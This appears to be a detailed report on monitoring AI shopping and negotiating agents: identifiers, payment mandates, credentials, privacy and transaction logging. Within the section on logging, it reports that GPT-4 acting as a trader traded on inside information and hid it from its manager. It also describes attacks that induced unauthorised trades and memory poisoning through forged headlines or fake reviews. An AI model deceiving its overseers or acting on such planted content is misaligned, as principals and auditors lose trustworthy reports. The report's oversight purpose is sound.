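# Monitoring the market-wide effects of AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

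## Agent-mediated transactions and who can see them

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions, such as buying a product or setting a price, with limited human supervision. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. An agent-mediated transaction is a purchase, sale or contract in which an agent acts for at least one side. These transactions make up a tiny but fast-growing part of retail in late 2026. Some of their effects, such as higher prices, hidden concentration, or thousands of agents making the same choice, are visible only when many transactions are examined together. Population-level monitoring means watching the joint behaviour of many agents rather than one agent at a time.

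Most current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the system plans a step, acts on its surroundings, observes the result and repeats. Several companies can be involved in one agent. A model developer trains the base model, the underlying AI model that many agents may share. An agent provider adds the software that lets the model browse, send messages and pay. A deploying firm is a business that uses an agent and is accountable for it. An operator is any party that controls one or more agent identities in a market.

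*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on markets with AI agents, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, so a shopper with a buying assistant and a retailer with a sales agent are both principals. A chatbot that lists three washing machines but leaves the purchase to the shopper does not count as mediating a transaction here, however much it influenced the choice. Whether such cases are counted makes a large difference to the published figures.

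### How much agents buy

People use "AI shopping" to refer to three different quantities. Forter, a fraud-prevention company that sees orders across a large network of merchants, distinguishes them in *Agentic BFCM* (2026). AI-referred traffic is the number of shoppers who click through to a store from an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are orders that an AI agent itself placed.

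By the first two measures, AI was widely used on the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Adobe measured 91% more AI-generated traffic to US retail sites than a year earlier, and that Salesforce measured 123% more AI-referred traffic. Before the season, Salesforce had forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending that week, about a fifth. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers intended to use AI that weekend.

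Agents completed only a small share of purchases. Stripe, a payment processor whose Link wallet connects AI assistants to shoppers' accounts, recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders over the four days, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend of 2025, so agents accounted for about one dollar in every 2,000, or less if Stripe's overall volume grew in 2026. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the rate at about one order in 6,150. That rate counts orders rather than dollars, and agents place larger orders, averaging $218 this season on Forter's network against $98 for direct purchases. If that ratio held generally, one order in 6,150 would come to about one dollar in 2,800, which is closer to the Stripe estimate.

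Growth from this small base has been very fast. Stripe's own release, which FinWave Japan summarised in *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), put agent spending at up to 115 times its level on 1 September, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. That rate was reached around a seasonal peak, and nobody has yet observed a full year of such sales. On Forter's network, agent orders were 197 times their level in the previous peak season but only 16 times their level in the first week of September. The two companies' multiples are hard to compare because Stripe counts money and Forter counts orders, on different networks. Stripe's head of economic research also described the technology as three months old, and a multiple measured from so recent a start is weak evidence of market share.

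The future share of purchases made by agents is uncertain. The chief executive of Accenture Song, a marketing and consulting business, said that agents made under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and that their share could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Reaching 10% from Stripe's share would require a further two-hundredfold increase. Trust is one obstacle. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

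These purchase figures all concern agents that buy. On the selling side, Reid and colleagues found in interviews around mid-2026 that firms mostly limited customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as answering queries from a handbook, while consumers' agents were beginning to appear as "users" of those services. A purchase negotiated between two agents is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary practice, but it is the best example to follow because it involves every party that might hold a record.

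### One purchase, seven partial records

Suppose a shopper needs a washing machine (the prices here are invented).

1. She tells her agent to find a quiet machine for at most $650, delivered by Friday, and gives it a means of payment.
2. The agent provider's software sends the request to a base model, which may belong to another company. Following the model's plan, the agent reads listings on several sites and discards most of them.
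3. On one marketplace it opens a conversation with a merchant's sales agent. The merchant has given that agent a list price of $690 and a private floor of $600. The two agents trade offers and settle at $640.
4. The shopper's agent checks out. It either uses a commerce protocol, through which the store hands the agent its checkout directly, or works through the store's ordinary web pages, filling in forms as a person would.
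5. The shopper's bank receives a request for $640 and approves it.
6. The machine arrives, and it is loud. The shopper complains, and someone has to establish whether her agent misread the listing, the sales agent misdescribed the product, or she never made the requirement clear.

No party has the whole story. The table gives the usual division when each role belongs to a separate company.

| Party | What it can record | What it misses |
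|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Her request, the receipt, the machine itself | Offers the agent rejected; any payment or default that steered the choice |
| Agent provider | The request, pages read, messages exchanged, the final choice | The merchant's floor; what other providers' agents did |
| Model developer | Text passing through the model, if it hosts the model | Often the shopper's identity and whether the sale went through; everything, if the provider runs the model itself |
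| Marketplace | Listings, visits and messages on its own site, the sale price | The $650 limit; searches on rival sites; sometimes the fact that the visitor was an agent |
| Merchant | Its own agent's instructions and messages, stock, price, delivery | The $650 limit; competing offers; the base model behind the buyer |
| Bank | Payer, merchant, amount, time | The request, the negotiation, usually the item |
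| Regulator | Complaints, public prices, whatever it demands from the others | Nearly everything until it asks, and anything that nobody kept |

A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A panel at a banking conference discussed this problem in November (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Six banks had already asked for transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). Other major US banks are finding and removing unauthorised agents that act inside customer accounts (PYMNTS, *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts*, 2026), and JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers give them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan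 Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Blocking agents may protect customers, but it also creates an incentive to disguise agents as people, which would make them harder to count in the bank's data.

A marketplace's ability to record a transaction depends on who supplies the buying agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform sees only what a bring-your-own agent shares with it. When the platform lends the agent, it occupies both the marketplace and agent-provider rows of the table and holds the request, the search and the sale. The shopper is then less able to check on the platform, since the borrowed agent may favour the platform's interests or ignore offers elsewhere. LaMontagne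 similarly notes in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that a shopper buying insurance may be pleased with the price but unable to tell whether it was the best one or whether the agent had a reason to promote a sponsored product.

Whether merchants can recognise an agent also depends on how it checks out. An agent that uses a protocol identifies itself, while one that operates the store's pages may be mistaken for a person, or for a bot that store security blocks. Store pages accounted for 15% of the agent orders that Forter detected in the week of 7 September 2026 and 80% in the week of 23 November. During that period Meta launched Muse, an assistant that buys through store pages and was soon placing about half of all agent orders on the network. So as agent commerce grew, most of it moved to store pages, where merchants have more trouble recognising it. Any agents that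 Forter mistook for people would be missing from every figure above.

### Why well-behaved agents can still make a bad market

A regulator could test both agents in the washing-machine sale, find them honest and competent, and still face a market that serves shoppers badly. Shahidi and colleagues explain how, starting from Ronald Coase's 1937 observation that using a market has costs, which come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Agents can do this work very cheaply.

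Much of the effect should be good for buyers. An agent can compare every machine on sale, whereas a person would tire after a few. Advertising that carries no information should sway it less, and it should choose better where sellers now profit from customers' mistakes, as with phone contracts that do not match how much customers use their phones. Because an agent is limited mainly by computing power, rather than by time and patience as a person is, it can also hold many negotiations at once and start them far earlier.

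When everyone does this together, the first problem is congestion. Software that writes job applications with little effort helps each applicant, but employers then receive a flood of applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Similarly, if 1,000 people shopping for an appliance each ask three merchants for a quote, merchants answer 3,000 requests; if their agents each ask 40, merchants answer 40,000 and still sell 1,000 machines. The extra work leads to higher prices, access fees or slower replies. No individual agent has done anything wrong, and its principal would lose out by telling it to ask fewer merchants.

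Sellers who can no longer rely on shoppers getting tired of comparing prices have reason to obfuscate them, for instance by advertising an appliance at $560 and adding charges for delivery, connection and removal of the old one late in the conversation. Even without such tactics, easier search doesn't necessarily lower prices. Where products differ, an agent that finds the one closest to its user's taste also gives the user less reason to switch to save a few dollars, so the seller can charge more. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but this largely failed to happen.

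The paper bases its argument on theory and earlier online markets. It contains no measurements of markets full of agents, and it leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. I think this is the strongest reason for monitoring, because the theory identifies opposing forces but can't be used to determine which is larger.

Agents that each work well can also produce a bad result together if their errors are correlated. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider agents that buy on people's behalf but slightly misjudge what those people want. Prices still reflect real wants if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average zero. If the mistakes share a cause, they no longer cancel. For *n* agents whose errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].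 Suppose 10,000 agents are buying, and each agent's estimate of what its principal would pay is typically off by $50. If the errors are independent, the average is off by about 50 cents. If their correlation is only 0.1, the average is off by about $16, and adding more agents barely helps. Testing one agent at a time would give the same $50 in both cases.

Agents' mistakes may also benefit consumers overall. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices change demand in a way that lowers market prices, in some cases by enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. A monitor that only counted errors could therefore report a net benefit as a harm.

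### What a monitor has to find out

Six questions follow, and most of them need records from more than one row of the table.

- How much do agents transact? The answer needs completed purchases, by number and value, as a share of all purchases. Banks and payment processors come closest to having it, but only for agents they recognise.
- At what prices? The useful comparison is between the same product bought with and without an agent at the same time. Averages mislead. Travel made up over 40% of agent spending on Stripe in early and mid-November, and retail made up 63% on Black Friday; since travel orders run much larger, the average agent order could fall without any price changing. Where prices do rise, the monitor must also ask whether sellers' agents have come to coordinate them.
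- Who gains? In the example, the shopper would have paid up to $650 and the merchant would have accepted $600. At $640, the merchant keeps $40 of the $50 between them. Working that out takes the limit from the agent provider's records and the floor from the merchant's, and neither company has much reason to show its number to the other.
- How concentrated is control? Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November. Brand shares can understate concentration, because agents with different names may share a base model or an operator.
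- Do agents act alike? This takes many agents' decisions in similar circumstances, including the offers they turned down, which leave no trace in payment data.
- How often do they err? The loud washing machine counts as an error only when someone sets the purchase beside the original request.

Answering several of these questions also depends on an agent identifier, a mark in a message or record that shows which agent acted and, ideally, for whom.

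### Who governs the whole

Whether anyone can collect the answers depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by how much common governance binds the agents in an interaction, judged by the pair that shares the least.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as would happen if a marketplace supplied both the shopper's agent and the sales agent. The marketplace could log both sides of each negotiation, compare thousands of sales and change either agent, but outsiders would depend on its willingness to report what it found.

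In federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules. For example, a marketplace might admit outside agents on condition that they identify themselves and keep certain records. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and the quality of monitoring depends on what the rules require members to disclose.

In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any shared standards are voluntary. A shopper's agent that finds a merchant's agent on the web must verify it or proceed without trust, and the merchant's agent must do the same. Orders placed through a commerce protocol are closer to the federated setting. By late November, most agent purchases on Forter's network went through ordinary store pages, which are closer to the open setting.

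Reid and colleagues argue that failures among interacting agents cannot be reduced to failures of single agents, so governance should target the system. They also note that the same flaw can appear in every copy of an agent faster than people can intervene. A single firm can look for such a flaw across its own fleet, but in the open setting the evidence is scattered among companies that each hold records of a few transactions, and no one has the duty or the right to combine those records.

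## Identifying agents and the parties behind them

Sales records can support statistics about agents only if they show whether an agent made each purchase, which agent it was and whom it acted for. When records don't show whether an agent made the purchase, published figures can differ a thousandfold. A World Economic Forum article, summarised in PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), credited agents with driving more than $22 billion of online sales by Black Friday 2025. Stripe counted $20 million in agent-placed orders for the same weekend a year later. Stripe handles only part of online spending, but its share is far too large for that to explain the gap. The larger figure presumably includes sales that AI only influenced.

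Unrecognised agents distort some statistics more than others. Suppose a store sells 100 washing machines, ten of them to agents, and recognises five of the ten. Its measured agent share is 5%, half the true figure. If agents pay $620 on average and people pay $640, the orders the store counts as human average about $639, so it measures a price gap of $19 instead of $20. This error is small only if the missed agents pay about the same as the recognised ones. If the recognised agents paid $590 and the missed ones $650, the store would report that agents save $51, although the true gap would still be $20.

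When several orders come from agents, it also matters which model runs each agent and whom the agent is buying for. Ten orders may reflect ten independent choices or a tendency of one model, and the buyers may be ten households or one reseller.

### The original proposal

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers. A designer has to choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. A purchase may need an identifier because of what it does, while a request for computing power may need one only above a certain size. For a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party or both.

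The paper also proposed an "agent card", a set of facts attached to the identifier. A card could cover the underlying system (test results, past incidents), the particular agent (its tools, permissions and goal) and the people and companies responsible for it. A regulator that received reports of a scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut down the agent. Governments could also compile summary statistics from the identifiers.

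Chan and colleagues expected the companies that run agents for users to attach the identifiers, because those companies already handle everything an agent reads and sends. Agents that people run on their own hardware would need other arrangements.

No single identifier of this kind is in general use. Different industries have instead built four partial ones for their own purposes.

| Layer | What it attests | Who attests it | Who can read it | What it omits |
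|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The request came from someone holding a key published at a given web address | Usually the agent provider | The site and any company that screens its traffic | The user; permission to buy; often the contents of the order |
| Card-network flag or token | An agent, and not the cardholder, made the payment | The payment network, for agents enrolled with it | The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank | The request; rejected offers; the base model; payments made in other ways |
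| Signed purchase mandate | The user approved certain limits or a certain basket | The user, with the merchant signing the basket | The parties to the purchase, each seeing the parts it receives | Rejected offers; the quality of the agent's search |
| Verifiable credential | Whatever the issuer checked, such as that a verified person stands behind the agent | The issuer | Anyone to whom the agent presents it | Anything the issuer did not check; what the agent did next |

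### Signatures in web traffic

The oldest identifier is the User-Agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to a website to identify itself, but any program can send any name. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), adds a cryptographic signature. Under the September working draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a provider creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. Its agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and can then group its records by that address.

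A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that address signed the message. It does not establish who operates the agent or whether the user authorised the request, and a provider can abandon one address and set up another. The minimum signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the body of the request, so an agent could send a validly signed order for a washing machine without the signature covering the machine or the price. A missing signature gives no information about the sender, who may be a person.

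The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating the end user and detecting bots that do not take part. It also excludes interfaces between agents, so the negotiation between the shopper's agent and the merchant's falls outside the standard. A signature also does not show that an AI model made the decision. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. A ten-line script that buys whenever the price drops below $600 would then appear in the statistics as an AI agent.

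*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a site could check, and six presented themselves as a browser such as Chrome on a home or local connection. Providers now have a commercial reason to sign, because Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, recognises a category of "signed agents" by their Web Bot Auth signatures (Cloudflare, *The age of agents*).

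Agents also have a reason not to declare themselves without proof, because some sites refuse them when they do. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites under different names, using the same software and network address each time. They fetched each page several times as a browser to measure how much it changed on its own. When the program called itself ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused it and 5% sent an altered page. When it called itself Firefox, 0.5% refused it, and 5.7% refused it as an unknown bot. In a separate test of 326 sampled pages, Anthropic's own fetcher, working from the company's published addresses, received 77% of the pages that the researchers' imitation had been refused.

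About one site in five refuses an agent that identifies itself honestly but can't prove it, while almost none refuse an agent that imitates a browser. The researchers skipped login and cart pages, so these rates describe browsing and may not hold at checkout. Still, refusals during browsing add to the incentive to disguise agents, which banks already create by blocking them.

### Flags and mandates in payments

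Payment networks can mark the purchase itself. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The cardholder authorises an agent to buy, and the merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each tell that an agent made the payment. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Stripe's wallet for agents offer equivalent infrastructure. These systems generally replace the card number with a token, which the network or wallet can restrict to one agent, merchant or amount.

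For monitoring, a payment flag has a large advantage over a web signature because it is tied to a completed purchase and the amount spent. A card network also sees the flag at every merchant that accepts its cards. Mastercard could publish monthly agent spending by type of merchant without learning what any shoppers had asked their agents for.

That total would include only enrolled agents. If the shopper's agent types her ordinary card number into the store's checkout page, her bank may receive the same message as if she had typed it herself. Most agent orders on Forter's network went through store pages by late November, so the total could miss many orders unless wallets supply agent tokens there as well. Adding up different companies' totals can count some orders twice, since an order that Stripe processes on a Mastercard can appear in both companies' figures.

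A payment flag does not show whether the shopper authorised a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this with cryptographically signed records called mandates. The first version, from September 2025, had three types. An intent mandate recorded what the user wanted and the limits on the agent. A cart mandate recorded the exact items and price. A payment mandate showed the payment network and the bank that an agent had taken part, and whether the user had been present to approve.

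In the washing-machine sale, the intent mandate would contain the request for a quiet machine at no more than $650, and the cart mandate would contain the model and the $640 price. Together they come close to the auditable record that six banks requested. After the complaint, an investigator could confirm that the shopper had asked for a quiet machine, but not whether 62 decibels counts as quiet. The mandates would not include the offers the agent rejected, so an investigator could not tell from them whether the agent had found the best offer. The intent mandate could also hurt the shopper, because a merchant that saw her $650 limit would have little reason to settle at $640.

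### Credentials and registers

Verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, are more general. An issuer checks a fact and signs a statement of it, the holder stores the statement, and a verifier checks the signature when the holder presents it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares this with banks' checks on new customers, the source of the phrase "know your agent". A credential for a shopping agent could state the agent's principal and spending limit. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes, the agent would also have to prove that it holds a matching private key, so a thief who copied only the credential could not use it.

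Many organisations now offer some version of this. *AI Identity* (2026) lists Indicio, a company that issues credentials directly to agents, and MCP-I, a specification that extends credentials to agents that connect to tools through the widely used Model Context Protocol. The closest successor to the agent card is the "Signature Agent Card" in a draft submitted to the IETF in May 2026. It lets an agent's provider publish its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys.

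These identities do not yet carry over well from one platform to another. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, report more than 36,000 agents in the register of Agentverse, a cloud platform for agents. They say it is unresolved whether an agent created there could prove its identity or reputation on Amazon's cloud. An agent that works on three platforms may need three identities, in which case adding up the registers would count it three times.

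Several lawyers and technologists would go further and require or reward registration. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) survey the proposals in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Kevin Werbach proposes three tiers modelled on company law: a unique identifier, then a record of the agent's function and responsible deployer in return for legal protections, then a financial bond and a procedure for disputes. Avishka Wickramaratna would register agents together with spending limits and an expiry date. Blycha and colleagues want every agent engaged in "consequential activity" to be tied to a legal person from its creation, and they want other parties to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. That rule depends on merchants applying it, but a merchant loses a sale when it turns away an unregistered agent that is ready to buy.

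Existing law does little to identify agents or the parties behind them. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside the list. They also find that no national digital identity scheme in force covers AI agents, although a draft law in Vietnam would let the state link software to its owner's electronic identity. Even a complete register would show only which agents exist. To learn what they bought, a monitor would need each transaction record to include the agent's registered identifier.

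### How identities mislead a count

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The platform advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The 17,000 figure counts accounts, and one person can open several. Moltbook didn't limit the rate of registration, so anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Fortune (2026) reported that registrations passed 1.6 million within days.

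A marketplace with registration as cheap as Moltbook's would have the same problem, although Moltbook was not a shopping site. Suppose 1,000 agent identities spend $100,000 on such a marketplace in a month. That averages $100 per identity, which looks like household spending. But if each owner has 88 identities, about 11 owners are spending roughly $9,000 each, which looks more like reselling. The total is the same either way, so invented identities distort monetary measures less than they distort headcounts. An operator willing to pay the fees could still inflate the monetary measures by trading with itself.

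Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several identities and has them report good experiences with one another, so that a buyer checking its reputation sees what appear to be many satisfied customers. A seller can also use false identities to pose as several competitors, which can make a market look less concentrated than it is.

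Web signatures can cause the opposite mistake, an undercount. A provider may sign the requests of all its users' agents with keys from one address, so a site that counts addresses will record one visitor even if the agents act for a million shoppers. Neither the number of registrations nor the number of signing addresses is a usable estimate of the number of principals in a market.

Reid and colleagues suggest binding each agent to a principal and allowing each person only one root credential, from which all of that person's agents would derive their own credentials. Websites already try to limit people to one account by checking identity documents, phone numbers and payment cards, but these checks are hard to scale. When they fail, a marketplace can look for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar details or behaviour, as it does to detect fake reviews.

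### Issuing and revoking credentials

The technical standards for credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Commercial platforms can vouch for their own agents but have no incentive to vouch for anyone else's, and people who run their own agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that became nearly universal for issuing the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could issue credentials to agents in the same way, and note that none has done so.

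Vouching for the person behind an agent would be harder than what Let's Encrypt does, which is to confirm that an applicant controls a web domain, a check a computer can do in seconds. The issuer has to verify the person, and may be held responsible for mistakes. Banks would be natural issuers for shopping agents because they have already verified their customers, but several are trying to keep agents out of customer accounts.

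Credentials are also difficult to withdraw. If a thief steals an agent provider's signing key under Web Bot Auth, the provider can remove the key from its published list, but sites continue to accept it until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day with the setting in the draft's example. Meunier and Major state that the protocol has no revocation mechanism.

Verifiable credentials have a similar weakness, because a verifier that checks a credential without contacting the issuer can't tell whether the issuer has withdrawn it. Current decentralised systems rely on short expiry dates, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for agents that run for months. If credentials lasted an hour, a million agents would need 24 million renewals a day. A live check with the issuer would catch a theft sooner, but it would also show the issuer where every agent shops. Whichever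 method an issuer uses, it should also publish when a credential became suspect. Otherwise, a monitor will keep attributing the thief's purchases to the victim.

### Privacy and what a monitor needs to link

A record that ties every agent to a person also shows what that person buys, reads and asks for. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that once agents do much of what people now do, information about agents may amount to information about their users, and may be easier to collect because the activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could use it for surveillance. Meunier and Major likewise advise that signing keys represent a company or a role, since a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

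Supporters of credentials reply that an agent can disclose only selected facts. *AI Identity* describes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The shopper's agent could prove that a verified adult had authorised it to spend $640, without disclosing her name or her $650 limit.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme of this type for China, where binding an agent to a person is voluntary under current law. The agent's credential certifies that it is "bound to a verified principal" but doesn't include the person's name. The Ministry of Public Security holds the link between a reference number and the person, and the State Information Center holds the link between that number and the agent, so neither can identify the person on its own. This protects the shopper's identity from merchants and from a leak at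 either body. It offers much less protection from the state, which could order both bodies to cooperate.

Selective disclosure also conflicts with counting distinct buyers. The strongest versions make presentations unlinkable, so nobody can tell whether two came from the same agent. One reseller's 88 purchases would then look like purchases by 88 shoppers, and the Moltbook error would be built into the system. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to admit wanted bots and limit their request rates without tying a request to a specific sender. That may be enough for a site to manage its traffic, but a monitor could not use it to count distinct buyers.

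A possible compromise is to give each principal a pseudonym that stays the same within one market for, say, a month, and is different in every other market. A marketplace could then count principals without knowing their names, and nobody could use the pseudonym to follow a shopper from appliances to medicines. The drawback is that an operator active in both markets would look like two operators.

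Chan and colleagues would also give different users different levels of access to the data. Most users would see only aggregate statistics, and an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing names. They cite the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on traders above a set volume so that it can combine their accounts. A similar threshold for agents would leave the washing-machine shopper anonymous and identify an operator that makes thousands of purchases. The operator could spread its purchases over many identities, each below the threshold. To detect this, a monitoring body would need to link identities that share a principal, even if it could not see who the principal was.

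## What transaction logs must record and what they cost

A reliable identifier lets a monitor establish which agent bought a washing machine and perhaps for whom. To judge the purchase, the monitor also needs a log, which is a time-stamped record of what the agent was told, read, decided and did. Common software for building agents already logs some of this, as Chan and colleagues noted, but mainly to help engineers find faults. These logs can be nearly useless for investigating a particular decision.

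Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a consumer credit firm that used agents to check applicants' identities. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, while manual checks had taken several days. Internal auditors then found that the firm had logged the agents' tool calls (their uses of outside programs and data) but couldn't link those calls to decisions about particular applicants. The agents had also been consulting an outdated policy and asking some customers for checks they no longer needed. Guda and colleagues recommend attaching one case number to every step and logging messages between agents, since several agents may contribute to one decision.

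### A record of one purchase

For a purchase, a transaction number can serve as the case number. The table shows a record of the washing-machine sale, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifiers of the shopper's agent and the merchant's sales agent | Signed requests |
| Principal | A pseudonym for the shopper; the merchant's registered name | Agent provider; marketplace |
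| Base model and version | Model name, dated version, standing instructions, settings | Agent provider |
| Instruction and limits | Quiet machine, at most $650, delivered by Friday | Shopper's request |
| Offers seen | A: $640, 62 decibels, Thursday, sponsored. B: $615, 54 decibels, Friday. C: $585, 70 decibels, Thursday. D: $645, 50 decibels, following Monday | Pages and messages, stored as the agent received them |
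| Offer chosen | A | Order |
| Price | $640, reduced from $690, with no added charges | Merchant and bank |
| Tools called | Four searches, eleven page loads, nine messages and one checkout, each with its time | Agent provider's software |
| Approvals | Shopper approved the $650 limit; nobody approved the final choice | Signed mandate |
| Agent's stated reason | Offer A was the best match for quiet running and prompt delivery | The agent's own account |
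| Outcome | Delivered on Thursday | Delivery company |
| Later dispute | Noise complaint after three days; $640 refunded after twelve | Merchant and bank |

Logs must record the exact model version because vendors update the models they host, sometimes without notice. If an agent's choices worsen in July, an investigator needs to know whether the model also changed that month.

An agent that sets prices needs a slightly different record. Instead of the offers seen, the record would list the rivals' prices the agent read, its stock and costs, any minimum price its principal set, and the other prices it considered. A regulator could then check whether a price rise followed a rise in costs or a message from a competitor.

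### Why the rejected offers matter

The bank's record of this sale shows no problem, since the agent paid $640, which was within its limit, to a real merchant that delivered on time. But the agent turned down a better offer. Offer B was $25 cheaper and 8 decibels quieter than the one it chose, and would also have arrived by Friday. Offers C and D are weaker evidence of a problem, since C was louder and D would have come too late.

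A monitor can't tell from one record why the agent chose A. The agent may have favoured a sponsored listing or misread B's noise rating. Many records can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a monitor collects 1,000 purchases in which one provider's agents passed over a cheaper offer that met every limit. If sponsored listings made up 30% of the offers those agents saw but 80% of those they bought, sponsorship would be a more likely cause than random misreading.

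The $25 loss measures the agent's choice, not the market. If the sellers' agents had coordinated, even $615 might be too high, but an agent that picked B would show no loss. The log also contains only the offers the agent saw. If an agent visited one store and accepted the first offer, its log would contain no rejected offers, so a monitor has to compare the log with what was on sale elsewhere at the time.

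### What trading records can and cannot reconstruct

Financial firms have long had to keep detailed records, so finance is a useful test of whether anyone can reconstruct an agent's decision. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on trading agents built on large language models and asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The reviewer would need time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to the intention behind it, the model's version and settings, and a record of any human intervention.

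None of the studies recorded all five, and the most any of them recorded was three. A firm can use existing order records to show what an agent bought or sold, when, and on whose account, but not what the agent had read, what it remembered, or why it acted. Many studies kept the agent's reasoning, but few linked orders to intentions or recorded human approvals.

The survey covers only published research, and some firms may keep better private records. A single person classified the studies, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the results provisional.

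Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute for a record. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs the model traded on the information, and it usually hid this from its manager. An auditor who relied on the model's report would have accepted a false account. The agent's stated reason for choosing the loud washing machine is therefore the least reliable entry in the table.

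Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its original decision. In more than 4,700 repeat runs of financial agents on identical inputs, the most capable models gave the same result 50% to 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. If the shopping agent picked offer B on a second run, an investigator could not tell from that run alone whether the difference came from chance, a changed model or a changed listing. Saving the exact inputs and model version lets the investigator rule out the last two.

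An agent's memory can also connect decisions made weeks apart. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a forged headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares on days 3 and 5. A record of the day 5 order that listed only what the agent read that day would omit the cause. Likewise, a shopping agent might read a fake review in March, remember that the merchant is reliable, and favour it until June. The record should therefore include any stored memories the agent used. None of the agent designs in the survey recorded which later decisions relied on which belief.

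Approvals are easier to record reliably because ordinary software can handle them outside the model. In one design from the survey, the agent can only propose a trade. Separate software checks the proposal against the agent's permissions and issues a single-use token for that exact trade, which produces an approval record that the agent did not write. Researchers tried 36 attacks meant to cause unauthorised trades. An agent with direct access accepted all 36, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. The separated design accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate trades, though the sample is small.

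### Shared formats

Companies can compare logs only if they record the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is the most developed starting point. It represents a job as a trace made up of spans, each of which is one step with a start time, an end time and labelled details. A trace of the washing-machine purchase might contain a span for each search, page load, message and payment.

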